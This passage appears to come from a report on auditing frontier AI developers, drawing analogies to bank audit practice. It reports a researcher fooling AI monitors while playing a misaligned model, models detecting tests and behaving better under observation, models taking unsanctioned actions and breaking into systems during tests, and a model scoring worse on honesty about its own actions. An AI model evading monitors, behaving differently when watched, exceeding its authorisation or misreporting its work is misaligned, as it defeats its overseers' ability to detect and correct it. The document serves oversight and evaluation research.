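METR has also tested part of the evidence behind Claim 5, that somebody would notice and stop the harm. According to its June progress report (METR, 2026), one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misaligned model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also been able to read the researcher's notes. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same, because a model's written reasoning works much like those notes. This argument holds only while models have to write their plans down where a monitor can read them.

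On this evidence, an internal auditor at Anthropic could probably support the narrow claim that the models of July 2026 were unlikely to be able to carry out a long and damaging plan undetected. The evidence would not be enough to show that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and the auditor would report that gap as a finding even while agreeing with METR's best guess about the risk.

### Harm without outcome data

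Banks can check a risk model against actual results, as in the Basel test, because they survive the exceptions and learn from them. A frontier developer can't do the same for catastrophes, because it has no record of any caused by its models and must prevent the first one.

Sampling cannot supply the missing evidence. Suppose a developer would tolerate a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that a model contributes to a catastrophe. By the rule of 3/*n*, the developer would need about 3,000 years of use without one to show with 95% confidence that the model meets that limit, but developers replace their models within months.

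In March 2026, METR reviewed a report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and based some of its confidence on weeks of public use without a major incident (METR, 2026). This outcome evidence counts against frequent, visible harm, but it is almost no help in detecting a flaw that a model has hidden in code for a later model to exploit, because the first weeks would look the same with or without the flaw. The Nimrod flew safely for 30 years, and that much longer record misled people about a hazard that was there all along.

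Near misses are more informative. In the UK test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% range of roughly 11% to 35%). An auditor should not use this percentage to forecast ordinary use, because the testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards and deliberately given it internet access. But the result is strong evidence that the model could harm outsiders while pursuing an assigned task.

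A developer can learn from near misses only if it finds them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models broke into real systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet access. Anthropic found three by scanning about 141,000 records. The scan missed a set of records that also involved internet access, and Anthropic found both that set and the fourth incident while gathering material for METR.

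Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. This is a good completeness check, and refinding known cases serves the same purpose as planting them. But finding four out of four shows only, at 95% confidence, that the search catches more than 47% of such incidents. The rate could be lower for incidents that are harder to find, because people had already found these four.

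Controls can fail unnoticed for a long time too. According to the security writer's summary, Anthropic's separate section on chemical and biological weapons disclosed an eleven-month gap in the coverage of a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content. An auditor could have tested this control without outcome data by looking for the classifier's records, just as the bank's auditor looked for days on which the price-checking program held back no replies.

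### Models that suspect a test

Unlike a credit model, a language model may detect that it is being tested from cues such as an unrealistic email address or a conveniently unlocked file, and then behave better than it would in real use. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

It has become very common for models to consider whether they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports the same difficulty at OpenAI.

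The effect on the evidence depends on what a misaligned model does with its suspicion. In the worst case, it behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test. Suppose that a safe model always passes, and that a misaligned model that suspects nothing passes 20% of the time. If it recognises the test with probability *a*, its chance of passing is

*a* + (1 − *a*) × 0.20

The table shows what a pass is then worth to an auditor who was already 90% sure that the model was safe.

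| How often a misaligned model recognises the test | Chance that it passes | Auditor's belief after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 20% | 97.8% |
| Half the time | 60% | 93.8% |
| 96% of the time | 96.8% | 90.3% |

In the last row, the test has almost no value. That row is a limiting case, not an estimate for Mythos 5.2, because a model that considers whether it is being tested may not conclude that it is, or change its behavior. The model may also suspect a test without writing that down, which would make the true rate of suspicion higher than the visible one.

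One response is to count only the runs in which the model didn't consider the possibility. With 1,000 clean runs and a rate of 96%, that leaves 40, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.3% to 7.2%. Those 40 runs are also probably atypical. They may be the shortest and simplest, which gave the model little reason to consider it and little chance to misbehave.

In its March review, METR (2026) disagreed with Anthropic mainly about evaluation awareness, which METR thought might weaken the alignment assessment of Opus 4.6. In the August report, Anthropic argues that evaluation awareness only partly undermines such assessments, but lists as a limitation that it may be more common than the company believes. Mowshowitz replies that it could undermine them quite a bit, and much more if the model is dangerously misaligned. He seems right, because the auditor needs to know how often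 *unsafe* models pass, and evaluation awareness raises that rate.

A falling rate of misbehaviour also becomes ambiguous. When AISI replayed its cybersecurity scenario, newer Claude models attacked less than Mythos 5 but more often said that they were being tested. They may have been better behaved or just more suspicious, and an auditor cannot tell which from the attack rate alone.

Failures are easier to interpret, though a developer could argue that a model attacked only because it knew the target was fake. AISI faced this objection over OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which attacked software projects in a simulation and often seemed aware that it was in one. Robert Kirk, who leads AISI's alignment red team, answered that the model's reasoning was uncertain and that it attacked even "targets it stated were real" (quoted in Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*).

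Developers can make tests more realistic, for instance by giving the model plausible data and tools that respond as real ones would. They can also monitor the model in real use. OpenAI does this inside the company, and it also monitors its models during training and uses auditing agents to look for misbehaviour. Monitoring real use avoids the artificial setting, but it depends on being able to detect what the model is doing. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's findings, that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected. A developer therefore can't assume that monitoring will make up for the weaknesses of its tests.

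### A release that internal evidence stopped

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company confirmed the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Kanchwala (2026) adds in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within the scope its user had authorised and how it reported its own actions.

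An auditor should count the cancellation in OpenAI's favour. Cancelling a flagship product a month before launch is very costly, which suggests the people who test OpenAI's models have real influence. The bad score is also more convincing than a good one would have been, because evaluation awareness would normally make a model look better than it is.

The auditor would still ask what level of deception OpenAI would have accepted, and whether somebody had approved that level before the results came in. A comparison with the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, can show whether the new model is worse. But AISI had just found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models, so a successor could match it and still be unsafe.

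Cancelling a release also leaves part of the risk in place. Several of Anthropic's eight routes involve internal use of a model by its developer, whose staff may give an unreleased model more access than any customer would. Jackson reports that OpenAI planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model. To assess the internal routes, the auditor would need to know what GPT-6.1 Astra could still do inside the company after September.

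### Should safety cases meet audit standards?

Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but should not have been the one to make it. A developer loses money and customers when it holds a model back, and its competitors may be less careful. On this view, a government should assess the evidence before release, which would require a standard for that evidence. The severity of the potential harm is another reason to require this, since it would be odd to demand better evidence for a bank's fee assistant than for a model that might undermine safety research.

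The opposite view is that no developer could meet such a standard, so insisting on one would produce documents that only appear to meet it. The Nimrod case supports this objection. A company that must show "sufficient evidence" of something nobody can measure has a reason to make its documents more persuasive and to stop volunteering awkward details like those Anthropic disclosed. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) takes a cautious position. It acknowledges that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, but it aims to develop best practice with the industry that could later inform formal standards, and does not seek to impose requirements.

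Both sides are partly right, because audit standards set two kinds of requirement. The first concerns how an organisation handles its evidence. A developer can already fix its thresholds before testing, record which version it tested, keep complete logs, examine known incidents before it publishes and let a competent outsider read the full file. None of this needs outcome data, and METR's and Anthropic's own findings suggest that there is plenty to improve. The second is that the evidence be sufficient for the conclusion. Nobody can currently meet this requirement for the claim that a highly capable model has no hidden misalignment. The honest response is to make a smaller claim, as the bank's auditor did when the sample supported 1 in 800 but not 1 in 1,000.

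The smaller claim available today is mostly that models are unable to do certain things, and it will not last. Before Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on its capabilities. METR still thought the model was probably unable to automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that view partly on trends and on information from Anthropic. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure.

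People can also disagree about whether a model has already passed the limit. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also from November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had revised its definition of the threshold for automating research in the same August report. It may have had good reasons for the new wording, but an auditor would compare the date of the revision with the dates of the test results.

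A safety case that relies on a model's inability to cause harm should state in advance which result would invalidate it, precisely enough that the developer and an outside reviewer would agree on whether it had occurred. The developer would also need tests hard enough for a model to fail. If a model passes all of them, the developer no longer has evidence of inability, even if the model is still harmless.

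## Who could audit a frontier developer, and with what access

METR could review Anthropic's risk report because Anthropic chose to share an internal version of it. A bank's internal auditor doesn't need such permission, because the board gives the auditor a right to see the bank's records and question its staff. By late 2026, outside evaluators were working inside Anthropic or about to start inside OpenAI, with much better access than before, but the published terms don't let any of them stop a release.

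### An audit function inside the company

Jonas Schuett, who studies AI governance, argued in 2023 that frontier developers need internal audit. Internal auditors could find risk management practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risks and receive reports from whistleblowers. Schuett also warned that audits slow a company down and that senior managers can bring the auditors under their control.

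An internal auditor checks whether a developer follows its own rules, which outside testers don't already do. Suppose a developer requires the head of safety to approve a model's test results before anyone releases it. An outside tester can judge whether the tests were good. An internal auditor would take the last five releases and check who gave each approval and whether it came before the launch.

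Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, found little evidence that assurance at frontier developers covered controls like this one. Outside specialists tested particular models and certification bodies checked security, but these checks mostly left out companies' internal use of models before release. Developers owned by listed companies, such as Google DeepMind, will generally have internal auditors at the parent company, but those auditors may never have examined a safety case.

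### Four design choices

Gomez and colleagues set out four choices for a developer that wants an internal audit function.

| Choice | Options | What they favour |
|---|---|---|
| What to audit | The model, the systems around it, or the company's governance | A combination, because each covers gaps in the others |
| Who does the work | Employees, an outside firm, or both | A head of internal audit inside the company who brings in outside specialists |
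| How often | Yearly, quarterly, after an incident, or continuously by software | Yearly as a baseline, and more often for risks that change quickly |
| What auditors may see | Policies, procedures, records of daily work, or technical material such as logs and model weights | Broad access under security controls |

Auditing governance is cheapest and disturbs the developer least, so a company could be tempted to stop there. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that hackers broke into in 2017. It had risk registers and procedures for handling incidents, but its staff had not fixed known software weaknesses. Auditing the model gives the most direct evidence of danger, but that evidence goes out of date fastest. Auditors who examine only the systems around the model can learn whether staff would detect a successful attack, but not how often attacks succeed.

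Timing is also difficult. Gomez and colleagues estimate that major model releases are roughly 110 days apart, so three could occur between annual audits. A rapid review takes six to eight weeks, which fits between releases but supports only limited assurance.

Access determines what the auditor can conclude. Suppose a developer claims that it monitors every AI agent its staff use. The developer's policy shows only that it intends to do this. The monitor's technical documentation shows whether the design could work, and interviews and incident records may reveal that engineers sometimes switch it off. The auditor needs the logs to check whether the monitor ran on a given day. If a developer withholds technical material, Gomez and colleagues advise its auditors to give only limited assurance and explain how the missing evidence affects their conclusions.

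Developers have reason to hesitate to give auditors access, because each additional person who can reach a model's weights gives thieves another way to steal them. Limiting the access can reduce this risk. When Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI let it read the models' internal reasoning for a limited time and at a limited rate. Employing the auditors also helps, since the material then stays inside the company's own security.

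These recommendations are reasoned judgements, and nobody has yet shown how well they work at a frontier developer. The advice to combine employees with outsiders still seems right, because employees can see more and stay longer, but the public has little reason to trust a company's private assurances about itself.

### Outside evaluators move in

External testers used to examine a model mainly from outside the company, often shortly before its release. According to OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has supported independent tests of early model versions since GPT-4. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model come too late for some of the worst risks. A model might cause harm inside the company months before release. The danger also depends on the company's monitoring,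 which an outsider can't judge by talking to the model. The model may also recognise that it is being tested.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both responded by inviting evaluators in. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six people have company equipment and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in categories defined beforehand, and it decides whether a passage falls into one of them. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

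A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Transluce, METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit starting in early December. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes OpenAI's terms for METR and Goodfire.

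| Evaluator and developer | What it examines | Who controls the scope |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and how fast AI is speeding up its research | METR has broad access; Anthropic controls redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether anyone would notice | The two agreed on four claims to test |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | METR sets priorities within the agreed run and access |
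| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Transluce can ask for more access; OpenAI decides |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside a model during training | The work mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised employee-level access in September. Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that safety researchers think the programme falls far short of the promise. Mowshowitz agrees, but welcomes the pilot because nobody forced OpenAI to run it. Both points seem fair. A bank's auditor would still want to know which requests for access OpenAI refused, and Transluce has committed to publishing this.

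### Competence, independence and influence

SR 11-7's three conditions for effective challenge are a useful test of these arrangements.

The evaluators' greatest strength is their technical competence. Few internal auditors have the skill of the METR researcher who fooled Anthropic's monitors while playing a misaligned model. Time may limit the evaluators more than skill does. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR's first assessment inside Anthropic used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks and included about fifteen staff interviews. That is enough to study one question seriously, but not to cover a whole company's controls.

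Independence is harder to judge. METR relies mainly on donations, takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from frontier developers' employees. It secured commitments of around $71 million in six months, so no developer can threaten its budget. Transluce and its staff also accept no payment for their pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Goodfire's independence is more doubtful. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's work looks much like a contract job. In terms of the three lines, Goodfire is helping the first line build a safer model, which is useful but isn't independent assurance.

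An evaluator can depend on a developer for more than money. METR gets free use of developers' models and needs their cooperation to see anything unpublished. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with companies had shaped its process. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not, pointing to METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the independence rules for accountants.

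Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic published its terms, so the article doesn't cover METR's right to publish without a veto. That right is a substantial protection, but the objection about ties still applies. A developer could partly answer it by having a second organisation with different staff and funders repeat some of the work.

OpenAI also has to approve the individuals Transluce sends. It may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which is reasonable for people who will see unreleased models. But it could also use this power to select lenient reviewers, as would soon happen at a bank that let its lending managers approve the lending auditors. An auditor would therefore ask for a list of anyone OpenAI rejected and the reason.

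Influence is the weakest of the three. Evaluators can publish and complain, but developers decide whether to release a model. An evaluator's work has made a small difference at least once, when Anthropic found its fourth cybersecurity incident while gathering material for METR. There is no known case yet of an embedded evaluator delaying a release.

Transluce has the reporting line that an internal auditor would find most familiar. It can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the committee will receive its findings without redactions. Transluce can't halt a release itself, but the committee can, under the terms of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring.

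### What the public doesn't see

METR's first report from inside Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how much redactions can matter. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny adds that METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

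Although the redactions covered a narrow range of subjects, they prevent METR's readers from checking its conclusions against the full evidence. METR warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes a second reader more valuable. The report includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR about what it means.

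OpenAI's terms raise similar problems. OpenAI can request redactions and delays, though it may not remove a finding from Apollo's reports just because it is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This is partly reasonable, since an auditor shouldn't rely on conversations alone. But it gives OpenAI some control over whether Apollo can publish awkward facts that only OpenAI's employees know. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

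The most serious gap may be that Transluce agreed not to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If OpenAI kept using a model like the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra inside the company, Transluce could report its findings to the board's committee but not to the public.

### Graded levels of assurance

"Independently assessed" means different things in these cases, and a reader could easily miss the difference. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes that auditors report one of four AI Assurance Levels for each audit. The levels range from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous checking that would remain reliable even if the developer tried to deceive the auditors.

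At the lowest level, auditors can work largely from documents, tests and records that the developer selects, as long as they report which assumptions they didn't check. At the highest level, they can't assume that the developer is honest, so they need their own way to confirm that the records are complete. The bank's auditor did this on a small scale by comparing the chat log with the web server's count of sessions. An auditor of a frontier developer could do it by accounting for all of the developer's computing power, to rule out an undisclosed training run.

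On that scale, OpenAI's pilots would probably rank near the bottom, because they are short and OpenAI controls the access. METR's work at Anthropic may rank somewhat higher, but it doesn't come close to ruling out deliberate deception.

A board could mistake a high assurance level for a low risk, as it could with "reasonable assurance". One level for a whole company could also hide large differences between claims, so each claim should have its own level. *Frontier AI Auditing* also notes that developers may fix problems before the auditors publish. Fixing them is good for safety, but the report should still say what the auditors originally found, because a company that needed forty repairs probably has weaker controls than one that needed two.

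### What the law requires

Frontier developers have few legal duties to let anyone audit them.

| Rule | What it asks for | Does it require an independent audit of the company? |
|---|---|---|
| The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Someone responsible for giving the board assurance about the management of systemic risk; outside evaluations of models, with exceptions | No, but it expects internal assurance and, where appropriate, external assurance |
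| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025 | A published safety framework that describes how the developer uses outside assessors | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027 | A published safety framework and prompt reports of serious incidents | No |

The EU Code comes closest to requiring internal audit. Its Commitment 8 lets developers decide how to organise the assurance, as Gomez and colleagues explain, but the results must reach the board or an equivalent body. The Code gives a chief audit executive as one example of who could be responsible. Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

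An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required annual independent audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. The law that replaced it prohibits large developers from making false or misleading statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. An internal auditor can therefore treat the published framework as a criterion and check the company's conduct against it line by line.

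Anthropic says companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could meet that pledge with either a six-week visit or a permanent team.

### Are embedded evaluators like bank examiners?

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to resident bank examiners, government staff who work inside the large banks they supervise. The comparison fits as far as daily access goes. But US law gives examiners a right to see a bank's records, the bank can't send them away, and their agencies can order it to stop a dangerous practice or remove the managers responsible. Examiners also work from common manuals, so two banks with the same weakness should get similar findings. AI evaluators have no common manual, and Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, thinks inconsistent methods make their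 results hard to compare, according to EconoTimes.

The OCC funds itself mainly through fees on the banks it supervises, but a bank that dislikes its findings still has to pay. METR relies on donations instead. Refusing payment only partly protects an evaluator's independence, because the evaluator can still lose its access.

Evaluators do have one advantage over bank examiners, whose reports on individual banks are normally confidential. METR can say publicly that it thinks Anthropic's evidence is inadequate, as it did in October.

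A supervisor with legal powers may also fail to use them. Washington Mutual collapsed in September 2008 in the largest bank failure in US history. A Senate inquiry found that its main supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, had identified more than 500 serious deficiencies over five years without forcing the bank to improve its lending. The office had access and legal authority. It also got more than a tenth of its income from Washington Mutual, which could have moved to another supervisor by changing its charter.

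That failure is a good reason not to copy bank supervision uncritically. It is a poor argument for leaving the arrangement voluntary, because a developer that can choose and replace its evaluators has even more power over them than Washington Mutual had over its supervisor. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. To avoid the same mistake, a government could appoint the evaluators itself and legally require developers to give them access.
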